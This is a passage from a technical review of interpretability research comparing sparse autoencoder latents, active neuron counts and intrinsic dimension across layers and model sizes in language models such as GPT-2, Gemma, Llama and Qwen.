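If early layers mostly represent tokens, their SAEs should have more latents that respond to one word. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* tested this with published SAEs for six models. For GPT-2 small, the researchers looked at the 20 strongest activating tokens recorded for each latent. They counted a latent as responding to one word if at least 60% of those tokens were forms of the same word, the second-highest activation was at least 30% below the highest, and the word was not a fragment.

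Across Bloom's twelve SAEs, 364 latents qualified. Of these, 331 (91%) were at the embedding and 17 at the input to the next layer. No later layer had more than four.

Even at the embedding, where every activation comes from a single token, the 331 single-word latents make up only 1.35% of the dictionary. This is partly because the definition is strict. Without the requirement for a complete word, the total rises from 364 to 4,227. The SAE also seems to have single-word latents mainly for words of medium frequency. Two thirds of them are for tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, while rarer words presumably have to share latents.

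Wider SAEs have more single-word latents. In GPT-2 small, the share of these latents rose from 0.8% to 1.48% as SAE width increased from 4 to 32 times the model's 768 dimensions. This share is the count across all layers divided by the width of one layer's SAE, so the count rose from about 25 to 364. It grew nearly 15-fold while the width grew eightfold, with no sign of levelling off. The number of single-word latents therefore reflects the SAE's capacity more than the number of words the layer represents.

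For most of the other models, the counts by layer come from a different test, which selects latents whose decoder direction is close to one token's embedding and clearly less close to any other. Only the top 1% of latents in each layer can pass, and this cap may make the differences between layers look smaller. In Gemma 2 2B, the count is 157 at layer 2, close to the cap of 164, then falls to 51 at layer 19 and rises to 101 at layer 25. In Llama-3.1-8B, it falls from 328 at layer 1 to a single latent at layer 31, the last.

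The difference in the last layers probably arises because Gemma 2 uses the same table of vectors to embed input tokens and to score the next token, while Llama uses separate tables. A late Gemma latent that promotes "Paris" as output is therefore also close to the input embedding of "Paris" and passes the test. Llama's late output latents don't pass. Gemma's recovery in the last layers may consist of latents for words the model is about to predict instead of words it has just read.

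"Layer 0" also means different things in the two collections. Bloom's SAE reads the residual stream before the first layer, while Gemma Scope's reads it after that layer, when attention has already added context. This could explain much of why single-word latents seem so concentrated in layer 0 in GPT-2 but not in Gemma.

#### What happens when a single-word latent is removed

To test whether the model uses these latents, the researchers subtracted each one's contribution wherever it was active and measured the change in the model's score for the corresponding token. They compared this change with the effect of removing other latents of similar strength. In 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one SAE collection, the score fell significantly more for single-word latents.

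In Gemma 2 2B, removing a latent in the last quarter of the layers lowered the token's score 13 to 30 times as much as removing one in the first quarter, depending on the SAEs. But removing an early latent caused more change in the layers that followed. This is what we would expect if early latents provide information for later processing and late ones act directly on the output.

This evidence is weaker because Gemma uses the same table for embeddings and output scores, so a token's embedding is also the direction that raises its score. The test selects latents close to that embedding, and removing one just before the output will lower the score almost automatically. The researchers tried to compare these latents with others equally close to the embedding, but very few existed. In Llama, which has separate tables, the average drop was largest at layer 1 (1.83) and much smaller at layer 29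 (0.28), so the effect doesn't increase with depth in every model.

#### Do larger models have fewer single-word latents?

The share of single-word latents was 1.48% in GPT-2 small, 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B. A power law fitted to these figures has an exponent of −0.51, so the share falls to about a third for each tenfold increase in parameters. At layer 0 alone, the exponent is −1.33. Both fits use only three models, and the researchers present them only as descriptions of the data.

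The comparison between GPT-2 and Gemma has other problems. GPT-2's SAEs have 32 latents per dimension, while Gemma's have about 7 and 5, and width affects the share. The layer 0 exponent also comes from comparing GPT-2's embedding with the output of Gemma's first layer.

The shares may not be calculated the same way. Gemma 2 2B's figure for layer 0 (0.50%) is higher than its figure for all layers (0.47%), which is impossible if the all-layer figure is a total divided by the width of one layer, as it is for GPT-2. If the Gemma figures are averages across layers, the equivalent for GPT-2 is 0.12%, and GPT-2 no longer has the highest share. The fall from Gemma 2 2B to 9B is more reliable, since the models use the same tokenizer and their SAEs come from the same collection, but it is a single comparison.

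### How late layers turn content back into tokens

A model's final output is a score for each possible next token. Gurnee and colleagues discuss the idea that late MLPs do the reverse of early ones, turning ideas back into tokens. For example, a model completing "A famous landmark in Paris is" may represent the Eiffel Tower as a single idea, but it has to produce the name one token at a time, starting with "E" and then "iff".

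Lad and colleagues propose four stages that describe this change across the whole network. They deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy, except when the change was at either end of the network. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions, which suggests that later layers depend on its output. Swapping the last two layers was about as damaging in Pythia but much less so in GPT-2, so the final stage may be less distinct in some models than in others.

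Lad and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding after every layer to estimate what the model would predict if it stopped there. In the first half of the network, the estimates made little progress towards the final prediction, although other research finds that models build many of their features for facts, places and sentiment in these layers. The estimates began to improve quickly around the halfway point.

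"Prediction neurons", which strongly raise the scores of a small set of tokens, appeared at about the same depth. Their number peaked about 85% of the way through the network. In the last few layers, they were outnumbered by "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens. Groups of these neurons predicted whether the next token would end in "-ing" better than any one of them. When many neurons push towards the same outcome, a few directions could describe their combined effect on the residual stream.

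SAE latents show a similar change. Liu and Deng calculated from the weights alone which tokens each latent responds to and which it promotes. They counted a latent as token-related if its top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share that promoted a clear group of output tokens rose from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. The share that responded to a clear group of input tokens started high and became negligible after the first third of the network. The exact percentages depend on the thresholds, but the pattern changed little when they varied them.

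They also removed a sample of the output-related latents. This changed the score of the token that each one most promoted by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other latents in the same layer. Latents in the middle layers were less often tied to particular tokens, and their weights suggested that they had more influence on which positions the next attention layer attends to.

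In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether middle layers represent something more abstract than the next token. They studied models that choose between software tools, such as one for weather and one for translation. For each tool, they averaged the activations from two or three requests that required it. Adding the difference between two tools' averages to a new request's activation could make the model call the second tool instead of the first.

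To test whether the direction based on requests works only by raising the score of the second tool's name, the researchers compared it with a direction built from the output weights for the tool names. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama-3.1-8B, the direction based on requests changed more tool choices. Near the last layer, the direction based on names worked at least as well. The models seem to represent the choice of tool before they represent the name they will write. The experiment covers only one kind of decision, but it supports the same account as the findings on neurons and latents.

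### Does the model discard features, or do a few large ones dominate?

L0 may be lower in the last layers because the model removes features that it no longer needs for the prediction. Alternatively, most features may still be there, but a few components related to the output have become so large that an SAE can reconstruct most of the activation without the others.

An SAE can have the same L0 whether the last layers remove features or add a few large ones. Suppose 40 features of size 1, all at right angles, are active in a middle layer. An SAE needs 36 latents to reach an FVU of 0.1. If the last layers remove 15 features, 25 remain and the SAE needs 23 latents. If the last layers instead keep all 40 and add five features of size 6, the squared length rises from 40 to 220. The SAE can then leave out 22 of the weaker features and still have an FVU of 0.1, so it again needs 23 latents, although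 45 features are active.

*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* offers the first explanation for its results on BERT as an intuition, but doesn't test it. Its normalised loss can't distinguish the two explanations. For a perfect reconstruction, this loss is the total strength of the features divided by the strength of the largest one. In the example, it falls from 40 to 25 if the model discards features, and from 40 to 70/6, or about 12, if the model adds large ones, even though more features are then active.

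Suppression neurons are the main evidence that models discard features. Lad and colleagues identified these neurons by their effect on token scores, and suggest that the neurons might delete earlier features, rule out unsuitable tokens or adjust the model's confidence. Only deleting earlier features would clearly reduce the number carried over from the middle layers.

The evidence for large components is that MLP output grows through the network and peaks in the final layers in all 11 models that Lad and colleagues measured. Some of these components may have little to do with particular tokens. Sun and colleagues describe late directions that account for much of the residual stream's norm but have little direct effect on the logits. At least one of them appears to control how confident the model's prediction is. However, the strongest single direction in Pythia-160M accounts for less of the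 variance in the last layers than in the middle, so if large components dominate late in that model, there must be several of them.

Bloom's results for GPT-2 small give some support to the idea that features are discarded. In the idealised case, his fixed penalty keeps or drops each component based on its own size. Adding five large features would then raise L0 by five, but L0 fell from 71 at layer 9 to 54 at layer 10. Real features overlap, though, and large components could take up much of the dictionary and leave fewer latents for weaker features. The poor prediction losses in the last two layers also suggest that the SAEs may be missing small features that the model still uses.

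To tell the explanations apart, researchers could subtract the few strongest latents from each activation, train new SAEs on the remainder, and compare the layers' L0 at the same FVU, measured relative to that remainder. If we remove the five strongest features in the example, the middle layer would need 32 latents. The last layer would need 36 if it kept the original features, but only 18 if it discarded 15 of them.

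Sun and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which they retrained an SAE without the dense directions, but they used TopK SAEs, so L0 was fixed. They also removed the same directions from every token. The largest output components may differ between tokens, since a direction for "Paris" would be strong only where "Paris" is a likely next word. For this question, it would be better to choose which components to subtract separately for each token.

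Subtraction would leave behind small errors from the large components, which a new SAE might learn as extra features. Probes could provide a check. If a probe can identify the language or subject of a text as accurately from the last layer as from the middle, the model hasn't discarded that information. But probes can pick up faint traces of information that the model no longer uses, so a successful probe would be more convincing if removing the direction it found also changed the model's prediction.

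## Do measurements without a learned dictionary show the same pattern?

Most of the evidence so far comes from SAEs or similar learned dictionaries, so some of the patterns could come from the dictionaries themselves. Two measurements avoid this problem: the number of active MLP neurons, and intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many independent ways the activations vary. Both are usually lower in the first layers than in the middle, but they peak at different depths, and neither clearly falls at the end.

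### Counting active neurons

An MLP multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, applies a simple function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the function's outputs by a second matrix. Those outputs are the activations of the MLP's neurons. In some models the function is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so a neuron is active if its value is above zero. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream only when it is active.

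The number of active neurons can differ from the number of active features, because one feature can use many neurons. If ten features are active on a token, they activate ten neurons when each has its own, but almost 200 when the layer spreads each feature over 20 neurons. A layer can also have more features than neurons, because a feature could correspond to a pair of neurons, and a layer with 5,632 neurons contains 15.9 million pairs.

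Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, measured how many neurons are active in T5, a Google model that reads text with one stack of layers (the encoder) and writes with another (the decoder). Before training, about half of the 3,072 neurons in each layer of T5-Base were active on each token. After training, an average of 2.7% were active, or about 83 neurons, and the share ranged from 1.1% to 12% across layers. The first and last few layers tended to be denser than the middle ones, which is the opposite of the pattern in GPT-2 small's SAEs.

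Sparse neurons don't have to come from sparse features in the data. Li's group also trained image models on randomly assigned labels, and in every layer fewer than 10% of neurons were active. They suspect that training lowers activations whatever the data contains.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found a different pattern in Meta's OPT models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Dead neurons, which never activated in a sample of more than 20 million tokens, were common in the first half of the network but not in the second. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons were dead. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the remaining neurons also activated least often.

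Many of the live neurons in the first half responded to only a few tokens, usually variants of one word. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 of these token detectors. No single layer's detectors covered more than about 1,500 tokens, but the detectors in all layers together covered over 10,000, so different layers mostly detected different tokens. More than 80% of the detectors wrote a vector pointing away from the tokens that activated them. This is direct evidence that models remove some features from the residual stream, though it comes from the first half of the network, not the last layers, where L0 falls.

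Voita and colleagues think early layers are sparse because they represent a limited number of simple patterns, so the model can give some of these patterns their own neurons. They think later layers represent too many concepts for this, so the model has to spread them across shared neurons. If so, the higher share of active neurons in later layers partly reflects how the model spreads features across neurons, and the number of features active at once could rise much less than the share of active neurons.

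### Active on one token or used at all

Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, measured both the neurons active on each token and those active at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. Their model had six layers with 32,768 neurons each.

| Layer | Active per token | Active at least once in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | 13.3% |
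| 1 | 6.8% | 79.3% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 71.0% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 73.0% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 86.1% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 95.6% |

The share of neurons active per token rises and then falls across layers, much like L0 in GPT-2 small. The share active anywhere in the batch is highest in the last layer. Layer 0 uses about 1,340 neurons per token out of about 4,400 active in the batch, while layer 5 uses about 980 out of 31,300. A layer can therefore be among the sparsest on each token and still use the most neurons across the batch.

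The size of the pool doesn't show how many neurons a layer needs. In one run, layer 0 used 7,455 neurons. When Wild and Anderson trained a new model with only that many neurons in layer 0, the layer used 1,364 of them. They cut the other layers in the same way, and those also used about the same fraction of their neurons as before, although the new model performed substantially worse. The share of layer 0's neurons used in a batch also varied between 13% and 37% depending on the learning rate.

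### Models trained to be sparse

Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained models with sparse neurons in order to make them cheaper to run. Their MLPs have the gated design of most recent models, in which each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

activation = ReLU(gate) × value

If the gate is negative, the neuron is inactive. The training loss includes a penalty equal to a coefficient times the average absolute activation over all neurons, tokens and layers. Unlike an SAE's sparsity penalty, this one changes the language model itself.

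The main model had 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, each with 5,632 neurons. Without the penalty, an average of 911 neurons were active per layer. With the recommended coefficient of 0.00002, the average was 29, or about 0.5% of the neurons in a layer. The prediction loss rose only from 2.255 to 2.297, and average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 46.4% to 46.2%.

The number of active neurons was lowest in the first two layers, then formed a hump in the first half of the network, peaking around layer 6. Without the penalty, the hump peaked around layer 13. With a penalty coefficient five times as large, the number peaked twice, around layer 2 and in the last layer. All three models had low activity at the very start, but the position of the peak depended on the training penalty.

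The number of active neurons in an ordinary model is therefore a poor measure of how many features it uses. Two models with the same architecture and nearly the same performance had 911 and 29 active neurons per layer. The number of dead neurons was also easy to change. Over 30% of neurons were dead in the sparse model, but Cetin and colleagues revived nearly all of them by repeatedly adding noise to their weights. The average number of active neurons stayed at 29, and accuracy rose slightly.

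Neuron counts and SAE results also differ on the effect of position in the text. In the sparse model, far more neurons were active on the first few tokens than on later ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the first few tokens were the easiest for SAEs to reconstruct. The models are very different, but if neuron counts and reconstruction difficulty both followed the number of active features, we would expect them to change in the same direction.

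Most current models don't use ReLU, so their neurons are almost never exactly zero. When Cetin's group used SiLU, a smoother function common in recent models, all 5,632 neurons counted as active. Researchers then have to choose a threshold below which an activation counts as zero, and a fixed threshold has the same scale problem between layers as a fixed SAE penalty. One alternative is to test how much sparsity a model tolerates. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the MLP layers of several model families and found that larger models tolerate more sparsity.

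### Neuron sparsity and model size

Larger models activate a smaller share of their neurons in most of these studies, but the number of active neurons can still rise. When Li and colleagues widened T5's MLPs, the percentage of active neurons fell while the number rose. Larger OPT models had more dead neurons, and their live neurons activated less often.

Cetin and colleagues changed the number of layers instead, keeping 5,632 neurons in each. The average number of active neurons per layer fell from 39 in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 8 layers to 24 in one with 2 billion parameters and 38 layers. The total across all layers rose from about 310 active neurons per token to about 910. The penalty can't easily explain the fall per layer, because it was averaged over layers and so was weaker on each layer of the deeper model. But the larger model also trained on four times as much text.

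### Estimating intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the smallest number of coordinates needed to specify a point in it without losing much information. A thin wire coiled in a room has an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though the coil extends in three dimensions, because the distance along the wire is enough to locate any point on it.

For language models, each point is usually the activation at the last token of a text, and researchers repeat the measurement at each layer using thousands of texts. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) points out that the residual stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer, which makes layers easier to compare than in many image networks. Using only the last token excludes the unusually long vectors at the first token, which can distort SAE measurements.

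A common method, TwoNN, uses each point's two nearest neighbours. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, applied it in these steps:

1. For each point, measure the distances r₁ and r₂ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.
2. Calculate the ratio μ = r₂/r₁.
3. Find the dimension d that best fits the distribution of these ratios.

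If points are evenly spread around each location, the probability that μ exceeds some value x is x⁻ᵈ. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points on a line, a quarter of those on a flat surface, and only one in 1,024 of those in ten dimensions. With N points, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

d = N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N)

If ln μ averages 0.05, meaning the second neighbour is typically about 5% further away than the first, the estimate is 20.

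The distances to a point's two nearest neighbours may differ mainly because of noise. A later method called GRIDE therefore compares the distances to farther neighbours, such as the fourth and eighth. Researchers try several distances and look for a range over which the estimate is stable.

### Where intrinsic dimension peaks

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) used GRIDE to estimate intrinsic dimension in five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. All had 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. The texts were 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and the Pile, a mixed collection. The estimates were in the tens, far below 4,096. In four of the models, intrinsic dimension was high from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20. In OPT, the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models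 had a second peak near the end, which was as high as the first in OLMo and smaller in the others.

The main peak depended on training and on meaningful text. Untrained models lacked it, and shuffling the words kept the dimension low throughout. In the layers at the peak, probes became worse at recovering the text's length and words, and reached roughly their best accuracy on grammar and meaning. This fits the neuron and SAE evidence that models build more abstract features after the first layers.

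The effect of shuffling depends on which points researchers compare. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) used all 1,024 tokens of a single text instead of the last tokens of many texts. It also found that intrinsic dimension peaks in the early to middle layers, but shuffling made the peak higher. Tokens in a coherent passage share a subject, which may make their activations more alike, and shuffling removes some of what they share.

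The best evidence on model size comes from Valeriani's group, who studied protein and image transformers. Larger models had higher peaks in intrinsic dimension but similar values after the peak. In protein models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the intrinsic dimension peaked in the first third of the network at about 20, 25 and 32, then fell to between 5 and 7. In image models with 76 million to 1.4 billion parameters, it peaked at about 25, 28 and 32, then fell to about 22. The peak was only 1.6 times as high in the largest protein model as in the smallest, although the activations had more than five times as many dimensions.

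Language models may not follow the same trend. Cheng and colleagues also found the peak in a smaller and a larger Pythia model, so it isn't limited to one model size. Among their five main models, those that predicted text better tended to have higher peaks, but the correlation was weak (−0.46 between peak height and prediction loss, p = 0.09).

### Does intrinsic dimension really rise?

Schulte and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that these estimates can't be tracking the true intrinsic dimension. Their proof applies to functions that stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, which include almost all neural network layers. Such a function can bend or stretch a line but can't turn it into a surface, so the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next.

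A language model has a finite vocabulary, so there are only finitely many texts of a given length, and each layer has only finitely many possible activations on them. A finite set of points has dimension zero by the standard mathematical definitions.

But the estimates may still measure something useful. A ribbon a metre long and a millimetre wide looks like a line from a distance. If we stretch it to a metre wide, it looks like a surface, although it always had two dimensions. Layers can similarly enlarge differences between activations that were previously too small to matter.

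Schulte and Rügamer found evidence for this in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Over the early layers, the distances to nearer and farther neighbours grew by similar amounts, which brought their ratios closer to 1 and raised the dimension estimates. Multiplying all the distances by the same factor would have left the ratios unchanged. Suppose instead that a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances of 1 and 1.5, and a layer adds new information, at right angles to the old, that increases both *squared* distances by 10. The distances become 3.32 and 3.50, so the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.06, and the point's contribution to the average falls from 0.41 to 0.05. If every point changed this way, the estimated dimension would rise from about 2.5 to 19.

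They also used an entropy to measure how evenly the variance of the activations was spread over linear directions. This entropy rose and fell across layers in almost the same way as estimated intrinsic dimension, so they suggest interpreting the peak as the depth at which variance is spread over the most directions.

### Few dimensions, many features

A layer's intrinsic dimension can be much smaller than its number of features. Suppose a layer has 100,000 features, of which 30 are active on any one token, each with a strength that can vary independently. If we change one activation slightly without switching any features on or off, it can move in 30 independent directions, so the intrinsic dimension near that point is 30. In this idealised case, intrinsic dimension equals L0 and doesn't depend on the total number of features.

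In practice, estimates of dimension can be well below the number of active features. Two features that always have the same strength add only one dimension between them, and features that are only on or off add none by the strict definition. A continuous quantity also adds only one dimension, even if an SAE covers it with dozens of latents, as in the experiment with points around a circle.

The samples also contain too few texts to measure the dimension so precisely. There are far more ways to choose 30 features from 100,000 than the 10,000 texts in a typical sample, so a point's nearest neighbours will rarely have the same features active. Schulte and Rügamer also showed that the estimators underestimate the dimension more as its true value rises. An L0 of 71 is therefore compatible with an estimated dimension in the tens, and we can't infer the layer's total number of features from either.

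### Do the peaks line up?

The table compares the depth of the peak in several studies. The percentages are approximate because some studies number layers from 0 and others from 1.

| Measure | Model | Position of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| L0 of Bloom's SAEs | GPT-2 small | Layer 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Active latents per layer in the cross-layer transcoder | Qwen3-8B | Layer 16 of 36 (44%) |
| Active neurons, Wild and Anderson | Six-layer ReLU model | Third layer of 6 (50%) |
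| Active neurons without a penalty, Cetin and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters | About layer 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Active neurons with the recommended penalty, Cetin and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters | About layer 6 of 28 (21%) |
| Intrinsic dimension, Cheng and colleagues | Llama, Mistral, Pythia, OLMo | About layers 7–20 of 32 (22–63%) |
| Intrinsic dimension, Cheng and colleagues | OPT | About layers 17–23 of 32 (53–72%) |

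In every row, the peak comes after the first few layers and before the last one. The exact positions vary too much to support a common depth, partly because the measurements come from different sites. Neuron counts describe what one MLP adds, while L0 and intrinsic dimension here describe the accumulated residual stream. T5 is an exception, since its middle layers had the fewest active neurons.

The closest comparison comes from two nearly identical Llama models. SAEs trained at layers 8, 16 and 24 of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B had the highest error at layer 8, and the intrinsic dimension of Llama-3-8B was already high by that layer. But layer 16, where SAE error was lower, is also within the broad peak in intrinsic dimension, so the two results agree only loosely.

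Bereska and colleagues find that the number of effective features in Pythia-70M peaks in an early MLP. They say this mirrors studies of intrinsic dimension, but the study they cite examined image networks, so the patterns have a similar shape but come from very different models.

The measurements agree over the early layers, so SAE training alone is unlikely to cause the rise in L0. The activations themselves seem to become harder to describe with a few directions. The fall in L0 at the end has less support, because Cheng and colleagues found a second rise in dimension there, and the last layers of T5 had relatively many active neurons.

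L0 and intrinsic dimension could both rise without an increase in the number of active features. If a layer added random noise in many directions, distances between points would become more equal, the estimated dimension would rise, and an SAE would need more latents to reach the same FVU. Untrained models and shuffled text show no peak, which is evidence against noise as the main cause. But a trained model could also spread the same features more evenly over its directions without activating more of them.

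## Do larger models have more features, and more active at once?

SAEs need wider dictionaries to describe larger models at the same sparsity, and in two model families they also seem to need more active latents. Larger models probably have more features and more of them active at once, but some of the effect could come from the models having more dimensions, or from structure that SAEs fit badly.

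A model with more parameters usually has more layers, a larger hidden size (the number of dimensions in its residual stream) and more training, and most studies change all of these together. Hidden size is separate from the width of an SAE's dictionary.

### Larger models need wider dictionaries

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, up to GPT-4 itself. They label the models by pretraining compute, on a scale that spans a factor of about a million. Each SAE had 32 active latents per token. SAEs trained on larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding latents helped them less.

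The second result is about the exponent β in the usual formula for the error of an SAE with n latents:

error = a × nᵝ + e

Here e is the loss that extra latents can't remove, and β is negative. The closer β is to zero, the more latents it takes to reduce the loss. Gao and colleagues found a β of about −0.26 for GPT-2 small. Their joint formula for width and sparsity implies about −0.16 for GPT-4 at k = 32. They also trained SAEs on 768-dimensional random noise, which has no features, and got −0.04.

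| Activations | Exponent | Latents needed to halve the part of the error above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −0.26 | 14 times as many |
| GPT-4, k = 32 | −0.16 | 71 times as many |
| Random noise | −0.04 | 34 million times as many |

The GPT-2 and GPT-4 figures come from separate fits at slightly different relative depths, so the gap between them is approximate, but the gap is consistent with the trend within the GPT-4 series.

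The simplest explanation is that larger models have more rare features. Suppose we rank a layer's features by how much variance each explains, and the feature at rank i explains an amount proportional to i^(−1.26). An SAE that learns the first n features then leaves unexplained an amount of variance roughly proportional to n^(−0.26). If the variance per feature declines more slowly, as i^(−1.16), the exponent for the unexplained variance becomes −0.16. A model that represents many more obscure people, places and technical terms could well have this slower decline.

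More active features would have a similar effect, because k stayed at 32. An SAE with 32 active latents misses 20% of the variance if 40 equally strong features are active on a token, and 47% if 60 are. A wider SAE can reduce this error only by giving latents to combinations of features, and there are so many combinations that the error falls slowly as width increases.

The GPT-4 results partly support this explanation. In the joint formula, GPT-4's exponent improves to −0.22 at k = 128 and would match GPT-2 small's −0.26 at a k of about 330. So a poor exponent can be a sign that k is too low for the model. But any activations get easier to reconstruct as k approaches the hidden size, so we can't infer from the improvement how many features are active.

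The third possibility is that larger models have more structure that isn't a sparse sum of directions. Gao and colleagues suspect that the less structured components of the activations have worse exponents. If these components make up a larger share in larger models, the exponent would get worse even if the number of features stayed the same.

Hidden size by itself also affects reconstruction. A set of 32 fixed directions at right angles captures 25% of the variance of pure noise in a model with 128 dimensions, but only 0.8% in a model with 4,096. With k fixed at 32, any noisy part of the activations is therefore much harder to reconstruct in the larger model. Repeating the comparison with k at several fractions of the hidden size would show how much of the trend comes from this effect.

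There are some signs that GPT-4 has features that smaller models lack. Gao and colleagues tended to find more complex latents in GPT-4 than in GPT-2 small, such as ones that respond to the same concept in several languages, or to algebraic rings. But this observation was informal, and their GPT-4 dictionaries had up to 16 million latents, which made rare features more likely to appear.

Their numbers may also understate the difference between models. They warn that their 64-token passages may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. If larger models have more features that depend on long contexts, these SAEs would have had little chance to learn them.

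### A 32-fold rise in interpretable features

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) counts features directly and finds 433 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 14,022 in Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-fold increase for 16 times as many parameters. The paper concludes that larger models contain more of the separate factors that its method can find.

Their method trains one SAE on a mixture of layers. For each token, it estimates each layer's contribution to the next-token prediction by multiplying the layer's activation by the gradient of the prediction's log-probability. It then picks the layer with the highest normalised score from roughly the middle half of the network, and the SAE learns to reconstruct that layer's activation. The resulting count therefore covers a range of layers rather than a single layer.

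The researchers adjusted the settings for each model. In the table, error is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared length of the normalised activation. The last column is calculated from the hidden size.

| Model | Layers | Hidden size | Latents | Active per token | Error | Features counted | Share of squared length needed to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 896 | 7,168 | 32 | 0.17 | 433 | 25.1% |
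| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 16,384 | 64 | 0.24 | 5,319 | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 3,584 | 28,672 | 128 | 0.21 | 13,229 | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 128 | 0.30 | 14,022 | 5.5% |

Every dictionary had eight latents per dimension, so the largest model's SAE had 4.6 times as many latents as the smallest's. It also had four times as many active on each token. The count would probably increase somewhat even if all four models had the same features.

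The counting rule is a bigger problem. A latent counts if its activation exceeds 15 and it is active in at least four contexts in a sample of 10 million tokens. But before training, Zeng and colleagues rescale each of the model's activation vectors so that its squared length equals the hidden size. If the decoder directions have length 1, as is usual, a latent with an activation of 15 contributes a squared length of 225, which is a quarter of the vector's squared length in Qwen2.5-0.5B but only 5.5% in Llama-3.1-8B.

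So the same threshold is much stricter in the smaller model. At most three latents at right angles to each other could pass it on one token in Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 18 in Llama-3.1-8B. A threshold of about 7 in the smaller model would require the same share of the activation as 15 does in the larger one. This probably explains why only 433 of Qwen2.5-0.5B's 7,168 latents counted, even though 99.9% were active at least once.

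The comparison also mixes two model families. The count rises 2.6-fold between the 1B and 8B Llama models, but 31-fold within Qwen. A general effect of model size is unlikely to differ that much between families, but an especially strict threshold at a hidden size of 896 could easily produce the difference.

Even the smaller rise within Llama is hard to interpret, because the number of latents and the number active both double, while the share of the activation needed to count as a feature halves. The feature count rises from 32% to 43% of the dictionary. The choice of method matters almost as much as the model. An ordinary TopK SAE on layer 11 of the 1B model, with the same number of latents, gave 2,916 features instead of 5,319.

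Training the SAEs for longer seems to make little difference to the count, at least in the smaller Llama model, where three times as much text raised it from 5,319 to 5,579. So training budget alone doesn't explain the rise with model size. Some of the rise may still be real growth in the number of features, but measuring that would require scaling the threshold with activation length and trying the same dictionary widths on every model.

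### Tool-related latents in Gemma 3

The experiments on how models choose between software tools also produced counts for five sizes of Gemma 3. Wu and colleagues used published SAEs with about 16,000 latents for each model and looked at which latents responded to requests for 15 tools. They called a latent "shared" if its activation exceeded 0.1 for every tool and "specific" if its activation exceeded 0.1 for exactly one. The table gives the results from about 65% of the way through each network.

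| Gemma 3 model | Active latents per tool, instruction-tuned | Shared, instruction-tuned | Specific, instruction-tuned | Active latents per tool, base | Specific, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 104 | 86 | 9 | 91 | 49 |
| 1B | 67 | 12 | 125 | 48 | 19 |
| 4B | 60 | 31 | 36 | 80 | 73 |
| 12B | 52 | 24 | 56 | 77 | 62 |
| 27B | 46 | 18 | 60 | 79 | 72 |

The number of specific latents does not increase steadily with model size. In the instruction-tuned models, it jumps from 9 to 125 between the two smallest and then falls to 36. About 85% of the way through the layers, it is 16 in the smallest model and between 75 and 81 in the other four. Instruction tuning can matter more than size. In the 1B model, it coincides with a rise from 19 specific latents to 125, a bigger difference than between any two base models.

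As model size increases, the number of active latents falls at every step in the instruction-tuned models, but falls and then rises again in the base models. These trends are weak evidence about whether larger models use fewer features at once, because McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma 3 SAEs towards the same L0 targets for all five sizes.

Wu and colleagues warn that counts from different SAEs aren't directly comparable. The fixed threshold of 0.1 has the same scale problem as the threshold of 15. And since the counts cover only 15 tools, a model could have far more total features without having more for weather or translation. These results are therefore weak evidence against growth in the number of features, but they do show that not every count reproduces the increase Zeng and colleagues reported.

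### How many latents are active at the same quality?

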